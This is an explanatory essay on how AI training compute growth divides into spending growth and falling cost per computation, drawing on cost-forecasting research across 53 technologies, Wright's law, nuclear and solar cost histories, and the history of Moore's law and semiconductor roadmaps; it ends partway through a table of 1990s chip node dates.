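# AI spending growth and engineering cost laws: how far each can be extrapolated

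## Spending trends and cost trends: definitions and the arithmetic that links them

Companies train modern AI models by having computers process a very large body of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Researchers measure the size of a training job by counting its arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The total for one model is its training compute. A frontier training run trains one of the most compute-intensive models of its time.

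Training compute has grown quickly for more than a decade. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. That is nearly seventy times as many in under three years. How long such growth can continue depends on how much of it comes from developers spending more and how much from each dollar buying more computation.

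A spending trend is growth over time in the total money spent on something, such as the cost of the largest AI training run or the amount a country's railway companies spend on new track each year. A unit-cost trend is a change over time in the cost of one unit of output, such as a transistor, a watt of solar capacity, or a unit of computation. Unit costs mostly fall in the technologies discussed here. For computers, it is often easier to use the inverse, performance per dollar, which is the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys. Performance per dollar doubles when unit cost halves.

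### The compute identity

One equation links the two kinds of trend, and it is true by definition:

training compute = money spent × computation per dollar

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run, for example, cost about $40 million. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the run by that cost gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. A developer who wanted ten times the compute could spend ten times as much, wait until a dollar bought ten times as many operations, or combine the two.

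Over time, the growth factors multiply. If spending doubles in a year while a dollar comes to buy 1.5 times as much computation, compute grows threefold. Adding percentages gives the wrong answer here (100% plus 50% is 150%, but a threefold rise is 200%), and the error gets worse as growth gets faster. Logarithms do add:

log(growth in compute) = log(growth in spending) + log(growth in computation per dollar)

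A sensible way to measure each factor's share of the growth is to divide its logarithm by the sum of all the factors' logarithms. The shares are the same in any base. In base 10, the unit is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

The AI figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. The logarithms, the doubling time for training cost and the whole product row are calculated from its growth rates.

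| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
| Product of the two | 5.2× | 0.72 | 5.0 months |
| Training compute, as measured | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |

Spending accounts for 0.54 of the 0.72 orders of magnitude, or about three quarters. Compounding widens the gap between growth in spending and growth in computation per dollar. Training compute for the top language models has risen by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. If the same split held throughout, developers were spending around a thousand times as much on a training run by the end of the period, and each dollar bought about nine times as much computation.

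By the same arithmetic, if training budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at the current rate, compute would still grow 1.49× a year. A tenfold increase would take nearly six years, compared with about seventeen months now.

### How much the match is worth

The product of 5.2 matches the measured 5 more closely than the data justify. The match is only a consistency check, because the three series cover different periods and measure different things. The compute figure runs from 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of 4× to 6×. The dashboard lists no start year for the 3.5× figure for training cost. The chip series runs only from the first quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025.

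For each quarter in that last series, Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The 1.49× is the slope of a line fitted to twelve such quarters, with a 90% range of 1.36× to 1.66×. With spending growth held at 3.5×, the identity then gives compute growth of 4.8× to 5.8×, of which spending accounts for 71% to 80%. The estimate of "about three quarters" therefore still holds given this uncertainty in chip prices. But the growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The prices also exclude servers, networking and electricity, and the data cover the whole industry's chips, most of which are never used in a frontier training run.

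Changes in number format can also distort this arithmetic. A chip can do more operations per second if each one handles shorter, less precise numbers, and developers have moved from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit. A count of training operations ignores precision, so the count rises with this move. Epoch AI's chip series multiplies operations by their length in bits, which cancels most of the gain. In older figures, Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4× a year from 2016, and used a rate of chip improvement equivalent to 1.38× a year at 32-bit precision. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 3.3× a year, but Epoch AI measured about 4.2× a year for frontier models after 2018. The change in number formats may explain part of the gap.

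In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 machines and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9× a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3× a year, which agrees with the historical rate of around 30% a year that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for AI chips. The agreement is partly a result of how Pilz and colleagues made their estimates. Where no price was public, they estimated a machine's cost from its number of chips, which they also used to calculate its performance.

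The other set concerns the industry as a whole. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that own very large data centres, has been growing about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which is also the yearly growth factor Epoch AI finds for the computing power of newly sold AI chips since 2024. Spending accounts for 57% of this growth in logarithms, compared with 70% for the leading supercomputers and 76% for frontier training runs, so the split depends on whose spending one counts. The budget for the largest training run can grow faster than the industry's total for a while, because a leading developer can take a bigger share of the world's chips and use them for longer, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

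The growth can also be divided by physical cause, which is easy to confuse with the division by money. Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a frontier training run grew 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53×, and the speed of each chip 1.41×. By the logarithm rule, chip speed accounted for about 27% of the growth. But a faster chip does not necessarily provide cheaper computation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

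### What counts as money spent

The $40 million for GPT-4 is the amortised cost of the machines, meaning the share of their purchase price attributed to the time the training run used them, plus electricity. Buying the machines outright cost an estimated $800 million, twenty times as much.

To calculate the amortised figure, Cottier and colleagues charge a training run for the value its chips lose during the run. They assume that a chip loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve on it, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so after one year it is worth about 72% of its purchase price. They approximate the loss during a run as the chips' value at the start, times the length of the run in years, times 0.32 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). Three months on new chips would cost about 8% of their price. The spending figure therefore depends partly on the unit-cost trend. If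 chips improved faster, old ones would lose value faster, and the same run on the same machines would have a higher amortised cost.

The choice of cost measure hardly affects the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues get 2.4× a year from amortised costs, and 2.5× from both purchase prices and cloud rental prices. The choice matters a great deal for who can pay, because someone has to provide the $800 million before the run can begin.

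Such spending is capital expenditure, which pays up front for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings, track or cable. AI data centres are an extreme case, because the owner spends nearly all the money before learning whether there will be customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre requires $38 billion of capital expenditure up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

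### A total and a ratio

Training cost and performance per dollar are different kinds of quantity, although both appear as straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Spending is a total, and every dollar of it comes out of somebody's budget. A company that has used up its profits can borrow, sell shares or find a richer partner, but this only moves the limit to a bigger budget. The final limit is the whole economy, which economists measure by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. A spending total divided by GDP is its GDP share. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. Spending that grows much faster than the economy takes a larger share of it every year, so that growth cannot continue indefinitely.

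Performance per dollar is limited by physics rather than by budgets. It can double repeatedly without any increase in total spending, and a customer with a thousand dollars gains in the same proportion as one with a billion. But a transistor needs a minimum number of atoms and a minimum energy to switch, and the history of Moore's law (the regular doubling of components per chip) shows that engineers run into these limits long before anyone runs out of money. Money still affects the ratio indirectly, since someone has to pay for the research and factories that lower unit costs.

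Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that the rapid growth in compute used by the largest AI experiments had to end within about a decade unless the economy changed drastically. OpenAI had estimated that this compute was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold in about a year, while the cost of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. From these figures Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's footnote subtracts a rate from a length of time; subtracting one rate from the other gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, which does not affect the argument.) At that pace, the largest experiment would soon cost more than any company or government could pay. Carey added that Moore's law could then become the main driver of growth again, and experiments would keep getting larger, but slowly. Budgets can therefore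 be used to estimate roughly when the spending trend will end, while the unit-cost trend continues.

These dates are upper bounds, as Carey says, because spending can stop growing well before it reaches what the economy could support if investors change their minds. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest AI developers as planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. They therefore need money from outside investors, who provide it because they expect the trend to continue.

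The investor George Soros calls this kind of feedback reflexivity, in which beliefs about a situation change the behaviour that produces it. Soros (2014) restricts the term to situations with thinking participants, such as markets, which depend partly on people's opinions in a way that the weather does not. Pilz and colleagues describe such a loop in AI, where investment paid for better machines, the machines produced more capable systems, and these attracted users and further investment. The loop can also run in reverse. Unit costs seem less exposed, since investors' doubts do not change the size of a transistor, but the chip industry has long set its schedules by Moore's law, so expectations have some effect there too.

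The reasoning so far rests on definitions, so it doesn't establish how spending and cost trends behave in practice. Other technologies have had both kinds of trend, and their histories are relevant to three questions.

- How regular is each kind of trend? Anyone who extends a line into the future needs to know how far such lines have strayed from their course before.
- What stops it? A spending trend might end at a hard limit such as GDP, or much earlier, when lenders lose confidence. A unit-cost trend might end at a physical barrier, or slow down because nobody is paying for the next factory.
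- What is left when it stops? A budget can fall by half in a year, while the knowledge of how to make a cheap solar panel tends to stay. The assets that the money bought fall somewhere in between, and how long they remain useful varies a good deal between a railway embankment and a computer chip.

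## How regularly unit costs fall: evidence from 53 technologies

When past prices follow a falling straight line on a logarithmic scale, the cost has fallen steadily, but one technology's history is too short to show how far future costs will stray from that line. Farmer and Lafond (2015) therefore pooled data from many technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made thousands of forecasts from points in the past, fitting each one only to data from the years just before it.

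Most of the data came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The 53 technologies include transistors, hard disks, solar modules, beer and milk, but about three quarters are chemicals, plastics and metals. The data for many of these came from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The records often cover only 15 or 20 years.

### A random walk with drift

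Farmer and Lafond work with y, the natural logarithm of the unit cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a constant step down. Their basic model is:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here t is the year, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in log cost, and n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. A technology with μ = −0.10 gets about 10% cheaper in a typical year, and K measures how much individual years differ from that.

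The usual method, fitting one line through the whole record, treats a year of high prices as a temporary departure from the trend. In a random walk, each year starts from the previous year's price, so shocks accumulate and forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest log cost and adds τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The expected squared error is:

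K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, one for each year. The second comes from not knowing the true drift. An average over m noisy years has a variance of K²/m, and a mistake in the yearly rate grows in proportion to the horizon, so its square grows with τ². (When m is small, K is uncertain too, which multiplies the whole expression by (m−1)/(m−3).)

The two terms are equal when τ = m. When a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, most of the error comes from misestimating the rate. Epoch AI's price series for AI chips covers about three years, so it is weak evidence for the rate in the 2030s even if nothing about the industry changes.

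In practice a good year tends to follow a good year. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond write each shock as n(t) = v(t) + θv(t−1), where v(t) is fresh noise and θ is the portion of last year's noise that carries over. The expected squared error becomes:

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

This reduces to the simpler formula when θ is zero. With θ = 0.63, the value used in the paper, squared errors at long horizons are nearly twice as large as with θ = 0.

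### Testing the formula on the past

In the test, called hindcasting, they started from each possible year in each record, estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. Because a 30% error is small for DNA sequencing but large for milk, they divided each error by the technology's own K to put all 53 technologies on one scale.

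The average squared error grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, and the distribution of errors was close to the predicted one. Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Few technologies had enough data to test longer records.

They chose θ = 0.63 to make the predicted errors fit the observed ones, so the match is less independent than it looks. Averaging the values of θ from the individual records gave only 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. Adjusting one number to fit more than 6,000 forecasts is a small amount of tuning, and it could not have made the formula fit if the errors had grown in a different pattern over the 20 years. But the adjustment may be compensating for other faults in the model. There was also some sign of bias in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, with costs falling more slowly than forecast.

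### A worked forecast: solar modules

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15 from 33 yearly changes in cost.

For five years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/33, or 5.76. The square bracket is then 13.8, and dividing by 1 + 0.63² gives 9.9. Multiplying by 0.15² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.47 in log cost. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.5), or $0.50. About 95% of the time, the price should be within two standard deviations of this forecast, a factor of e^0.94, or 2.6, in either direction.

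The same calculation gives the other rows, all in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% band | Multiply or divide by | Chance of a price above $0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 2.6 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 4.3 | 8% |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.12 | 10 | 4% |

After 20 years the band covers a hundredfold range, so the trend is far from a precise law. Its direction is much easier to predict than the price. The chance that modules will cost more than they did in 2013 keeps falling, because the expected decline grows faster than the spread.

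The middle row's ten-year forecast from 2013 can now be checked against actual costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical module cost in 2023 at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, slightly below the central forecast. It also reports that forecasts of renewable costs made with this method have typically stayed inside their 95% bands. Costs could easily fall inside bands this wide, so the closeness of the central forecast is stronger evidence for the method, though it is a single case.

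### Wright's law

The model so far uses nothing but the calendar, and time alone does not make anything cheaper. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different variable. Wright's law relates cost to the number of units ever made:

c = c₁ × Z^ω

Here c is the unit cost, Z is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and ω is a negative number. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. With ω = −0.33, the classic value for aircraft, the cost falls by 20% per doubling. Ford's Model T also followed the law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

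Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) hindcast the costs of 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using both Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. The two laws produced nearly the same errors. When one law's forecast was too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts to compare there. It also had an advantage, because its forecasts used the production figures that later occurred, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

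The two laws nearly tie for an algebraic reason. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant r each year, Wright's law makes log cost change by a constant ω × r each year, which is equivalent to a drift μ. The error formulas for the two laws also become identical. For solar modules, ω is −0.380 and r is 0.318, so their product is −0.121, the same as the drift measured directly from prices.

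Yearly production fluctuates much more than this, but cumulative production smooths out the fluctuations. When production grows by around 10% a year, yearly growth in cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of yearly growth in production. This makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of output from that of time for most industries in the sample.

A lasting change in the growth of production would show whether costs fall with time or, as Wright's law holds, with cumulative production. Solar power may provide such a change. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so this growth has to slow before then. If costs depend only on time, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, it would cost $12 to $15 in plausible deployment scenarios.

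### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so cost can fall as output rises even if output has no effect on cost. Suppose costs fall 5% a year for reasons unrelated to output, buyers demand 1% more for each 1% cut in price, and demand also grows 5% a year by itself. Output then grows about 10% a year. Someone who plots cost against cumulative output will find ω = −0.5, a 29% fall in cost per doubling, even though there was no learning. These numbers are invented, but the model comes from the economist William Nordhaus. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses it to explain the problem.

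American military production during the Second World War provided a case where price had little influence on demand. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Production later levelled off and fell, so output was less closely correlated with time than it is in peacetime industries.

Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the next spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout, which accumulated experience explains better than current production volume does.

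Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data and estimated how much of each cost decline was associated with cumulative output and how much with a steady time trend. The cost declines per doubling of cumulative output below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Data | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Share of decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
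| Unit costs: 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The researchers concluded that experience and time mattered about equally, both in the earlier version and in the published one, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). The labour data support this conclusion best. The contract-price result is fragile. It excludes the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing and whose prices rose. When each remaining branch gets its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out an effect. The researchers also had no product-level figures for research spending, and that spending could have lowered costs while output was growing.

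The time trend is hard to interpret. In the labour data it is more than 25% a year, far faster than ordinary technical progress. New factories and machinery, which were also part of the war effort, may explain some of it. If so, more of the decline depended on wartime spending than the table implies. However, when the researchers tested whether total war production lowered the cost of individual products, they found no consistent effect.

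### What this means for a cost trend when spending slows

If output even partly causes costs to fall, a unit-cost trend depends on a spending trend, because somebody has to buy the output. For example, at the growth rate Lafond and colleagues measured for solar in their 51-technology comparison, cumulative production equals about 2.7 years of current output. If output then stopped growing and stayed level, the next three doublings of cumulative production would take 2.7, 5.4 and 10.8 years, or about 19 years in all.

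Over those 19 years, modules would get 55% cheaper under Wright's law and 90% cheaper if cost depended only on time. If the two effects contributed equally, as they did on average in wartime, modules would get about 79% cheaper. Costs would keep falling in all three cases, but extending the old trend would probably overestimate the decline. Assuming level output is also more pessimistic than assuming a level budget, which would buy more units each year as they got cheaper.

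### The technologies that dropped out

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, corn, sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, because the costs showed no statistically significant decline. They said they wanted to study improving technologies, but they applied this filter to each whole record, including the years they then used to test their hindcasts. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back would tend to fail the filter, which would remove some of the worst forecasts from the sample. The results held when they removed half of the remaining 53 at random, but that check can't correct for the technologies already excluded. The error bands are therefore probably too narrow for a technology chosen before its later costs are known.

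The database itself also favours technologies that got cheaper. It consists of cost curves that researchers had already published, and they are less likely to publish one for a product whose cost never fell. Lafond and colleagues, who used the same database, warn that it probably has a strong sample bias.

Forecasts can also underestimate how fast costs fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which expert judgement and both cost laws tended to do so.

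Even the technologies that improve do so at very different rates. The drift and K columns below are Farmer and Lafond's estimates, and the other two follow from the drift.

| Technology | Drift μ | Yearly change in cost | Time to halve | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | −44% | 14 months | 0.32 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 17 months | 0.24 |
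| Solar modules | −0.10 | −10% | 7 years | 0.15 |
| PVC plastic | −0.07 | −7% | 10 years | 0.06 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | −2% | 35 years | 0.08 |
| Crude oil (dropped) | +0.01 | +1% | none | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | +0.13 | +14% | none | 0.22 |

The technologies whose costs fall fastest also tend to have the largest cost shocks. Transistors and hard disks are therefore the most likely to see a large fall, but its size is also the hardest to predict. The general pattern gives very little guidance for a new technology with no cost record, since its cost might halve in a year or in a generation.

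Nuclear power is the most awkward case because it was a new, complex technology that should have become cheaper with practice. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and 2000s, and at least doubled in France. Costs per watt rose as more reactors were built, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. American builders lacked standard designs and faced stricter regulation and rising labour and material costs, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. France abandoned a proven American design for larger and more complex reactors of its own. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

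In China, nuclear construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Liu and colleagues credit domestic supply chains, stable regulation, cheap state finance and good construction management. Chinese firms make some components for half the price of imports, and they typically finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. Exchange rates and inflation make direct comparisons between countries unreliable, but the directions of the three countries' cost trends are clear enough, and they differ too much for reactor physics to explain them. China's experience is not strong evidence for Wright's law either, because China built most of its reactors after costs had stopped falling.

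A cost trend can also flatten because only part of the cost is falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of renewable power plants into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen about 12% a year. For onshore wind, turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year while the remaining costs have not fallen at all, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the remaining costs make up more of the total. The researchers therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a single trend line fitted to past total costs would not show. The cost of computation could also level off if chips keep getting cheaper but the buildings and electricity they need do not.

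## Moore's law: what physics allowed and what the industry scheduled

Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, one of the steepest declines in Farmer and Lafond's data. Moore's law is also the trend that people most often attribute to belief in the trend itself. Chipmakers published timetables for their own progress and organised research to meet them, so their history helps to separate physical limits from the pace that companies chose.

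A transistor is an electronic switch. Manufacturers build many at once on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, by projecting patterns onto it with light (photolithography). They then cut the wafer into chips. Defects ruin some chips, and the fraction that work is called the yield.

### Moore's cost curve

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the California chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a ten-year forecast for the trade magazine *Electronics*. A chip still cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and the military was the main customer. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore’s Law at 40* that he had mainly wanted to tell readers that chips would lead to much cheaper products.

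Moore's argument used a U-shaped curve of cost per component against the number of components on a chip. A simple chip cost about the same to make and package however many components it held, so adding components spread that cost more thinly. But a more complex chip was more likely to contain a defect, and beyond a certain point the rejected chips cost more than the extra components saved. The bottom of the U marked the number of components at which each one was cheapest, and that number rose as manufacturing improved. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, puts it at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to double every year, reaching 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component down to a tenth, and 65,000 by 1975.

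Critics thought large chips would hardly ever work, because only 10% to 20% of transistors did at the time. If each of eight transistors has a 20% chance of working, all eight will work about once in 390,000 tries. The lithography engineer Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* that this calculation wrongly treats the failures as independent. Many defects land on a wafer like spattered paint, and one spot can ruin two neighbouring transistors as easily as one, so an eight-transistor chip had a yield similar to that of a single transistor.

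In 1965 Moore thought existing tools could already make the 65,000-component chip he forecast, so the forecast did not depend on smaller transistors. Ten years later he split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors: 32-fold from packing in smaller components, 20-fold from larger chips, and about 100-fold from "cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space. He expected the gains from cleverness to run out, and lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years.

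### Cost per transistor

A count of components does not determine their cost, because a chip with four times as many could be four times as large. The economist Kenneth Flamm therefore uses a different identity. In the form given by Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, it is:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

"Good" silicon is the part that ends up in working chips, so a higher yield lowers the first factor.

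Technology nodes determined most of the second factor. Each new generation of manufacturing equipment cut both the length and width of the smallest printable feature by about 30%, which reduced its area to about 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of what it had been.

The first factor stayed nearly level for decades, at what Moore liked to call a billion dollars an acre. The cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, but a growing share of the silicon went into working chips. Mack puts typical yields at around 20% in the 1970s and 80% to 90% by 2015. Larger wafers also helped, because several manufacturing steps treat a whole wafer at once. Lithography tools cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier, but they patterned wafers 100 times as fast.

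If the first factor is constant and the second halves at every node, the yearly fall in cost depends only on T, the number of years between nodes:

yearly fall = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

| Years between nodes | Yearly fall in cost per transistor | Reduction over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 32-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 10-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 4-fold |

New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, but prices fell faster than 21% a year. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30% a year between 1974 and 1995. Continued improvements in design, part of what Moore called "cleverness", explain much of the difference for memory. Each generation held four times as many bits on a chip only about 1.4 times as large, so the area per bit fell to 0.35 of its previous level,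 which over three years is a fall of 30% a year.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out other benefits of shrinking a transistor. In their rule, which Kyu reproduces in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and the voltage that drives it by the same factor k.

- Current and capacitance (the charge a circuit stores per volt) both fall by a factor of k.
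- The delay of a circuit is voltage × capacitance ÷ current, so it also falls by a factor of k.
- Power is voltage × current, so it falls by k².
- Area falls by k² too, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

A 30% shrink corresponds to a k of about 1.4. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same area and switch 40% faster, without making the chip hotter. The rule also let engineers calculate years in advance what voltages and dimensions a future node would need, which made long-range schedules practical.

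Dennard scaling broke down in the early 2000s. When transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres (nm), current leaked through them even when they were switched off, and engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. The power used in switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency. With the voltage fixed, a 30% shrink combined with the usual 40% increase in frequency leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so it doubles the heat per area. Even at a fixed frequency, heat per area rises 40%.

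Chipmakers stopped raising clock frequencies around 2004 and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. The extra cores help only when programmers can divide a task between them. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year on standard integer tests from 1995 to 2000. The rate fell to about 33% a year up to 2004, and to 17% from 2005 to 2016. Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper every two years during this slowdown. A single trend line for "computer progress" would therefore have combined two trends that ended about a decade apart.

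### How chipmakers came to plan the trend

Moore co-founded Intel in 1968. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law as a business tool to direct research, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel relied on other companies for materials and machines, and could keep to the law's schedule only if those companies did too. Moore and close associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and later helped set up formal plans for meeting it.

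By the mid-1980s Japanese chipmakers had overtaken American ones in market share, which gave the American companies a reason to cooperate. In 1987 they formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, with a planned budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department.

Moore chaired the technology committee of the industry's trade association, which gathered about 200 people from companies, universities and government for a three-day workshop in Texas in November 1992. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how eleven working groups listed what each part of the manufacturing process would need over the next 15 years. The groups also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allotting 35% to lithography and 25% to metal layers and etching. The result was the first industry-wide technology roadmap. For the 1994 edition, the planners considered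 whether progress would slow but could not agree on how, so they assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years.

Each roadmap covered about five nodes. According to Kyu, companies were meant to pay for research on the first two themselves, since they mostly knew what to do. Candidate technologies existed for the third and fourth, and the whole research community would test them. Nobody knew how to make the fifth, so universities, government laboratories and consortia would look for new ideas. The roadmaps became international in 1998. They contained no plans for carrying out the research and no analysis of what customers would buy, and nobody had the power to enforce them.

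### What kind of law it is

The writer Kevin Kelly believes the trend is inherent in the materials of microelectronics and people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. Dennard scaling is good evidence for a physical regularity of this kind, because shrinking one dimension improved nearly everything else by a predictable amount. Moore also pointed out that the number of transistors produced each year grew smoothly even when the industry's revenue did not.

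The historian Cyrus Mody instead emphasizes coordination in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*. Chipmaking has many steps, and a change to one often requires changes to others made by different companies, which do not know each other's plans in detail. A shared target lets them prepare for the same date. Mody compares the law to economics as described by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called it "an engine, not a camera", meaning that economists help to shape the markets they study. Flamm's 2004 paper adds that companies probably would not have chosen such a fast schedule on their own, but each expected its competitors to keep to it and could not risk falling behind. Moore accepted much of this, calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1996 remark quoted in RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law Part 1*.

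Lécuyer's account is close to Mody's but gives Intel a much larger role. If Intel's managers set the direction and pace of the roadmaps, the shared target was partly a way to get suppliers and rivals to follow Intel's plans.

Another possibility is that Moore's law was never a single law. Moore's 1965 version had components doubling every year, or about 1,000-fold growth over a decade. His 1975 version had them doubling every two years (about 32-fold), and the popular version every 18 months (about 100-fold). Moore first counted components on the cheapest chip and later on the most complex one, and by the 1990s people were using the name for processor speed and the price of computing. In Mack's account, engineers at first mainly added components to each chip, and later mainly made each transistor smaller and cheaper. If people apply the name to whichever trend is doing well, the law will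 seem to have lasted longer than any one trend did.

Tuomi goes further and says that the law was never valid and did not drive the industry. His evidence includes Moore's 1975 lecture, in which Moore used a 16,384-bit memory chip as his latest data point but calculated as though it had 64,000 components. Intel sold that chip for only a few months. Most of the Intel chips that Moore plotted in a 1979 paper had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the "Moore's law limit".

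Tuomi's criticism is persuasive about component counts but weaker against the cost trend. Flamm's identity explains that trend without any doubling of components per chip, and price records show it independently. The other accounts are also more compatible than they first appear, because physics could set the fastest possible pace while companies decided how closely to approach it. Three later events help show how much physics and company decisions each mattered.

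### Faster nodes in the 1990s

In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a plan to cut the time between nodes from three years to two (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). The 1994 roadmap kept the three-year interval, but chipmakers then beat its schedule by a growing margin. The planned dates below come from Spencer and Seidel and are for memory chips. The actual dates come from Flamm's papers, and the last two are for Intel's processors, whose node names differ slightly from the planned sizes.

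| Planned feature size | Planned year | Actual year | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |
| 100 nm (Intel's 90 nm) | 2007 | 2004 | 3 |
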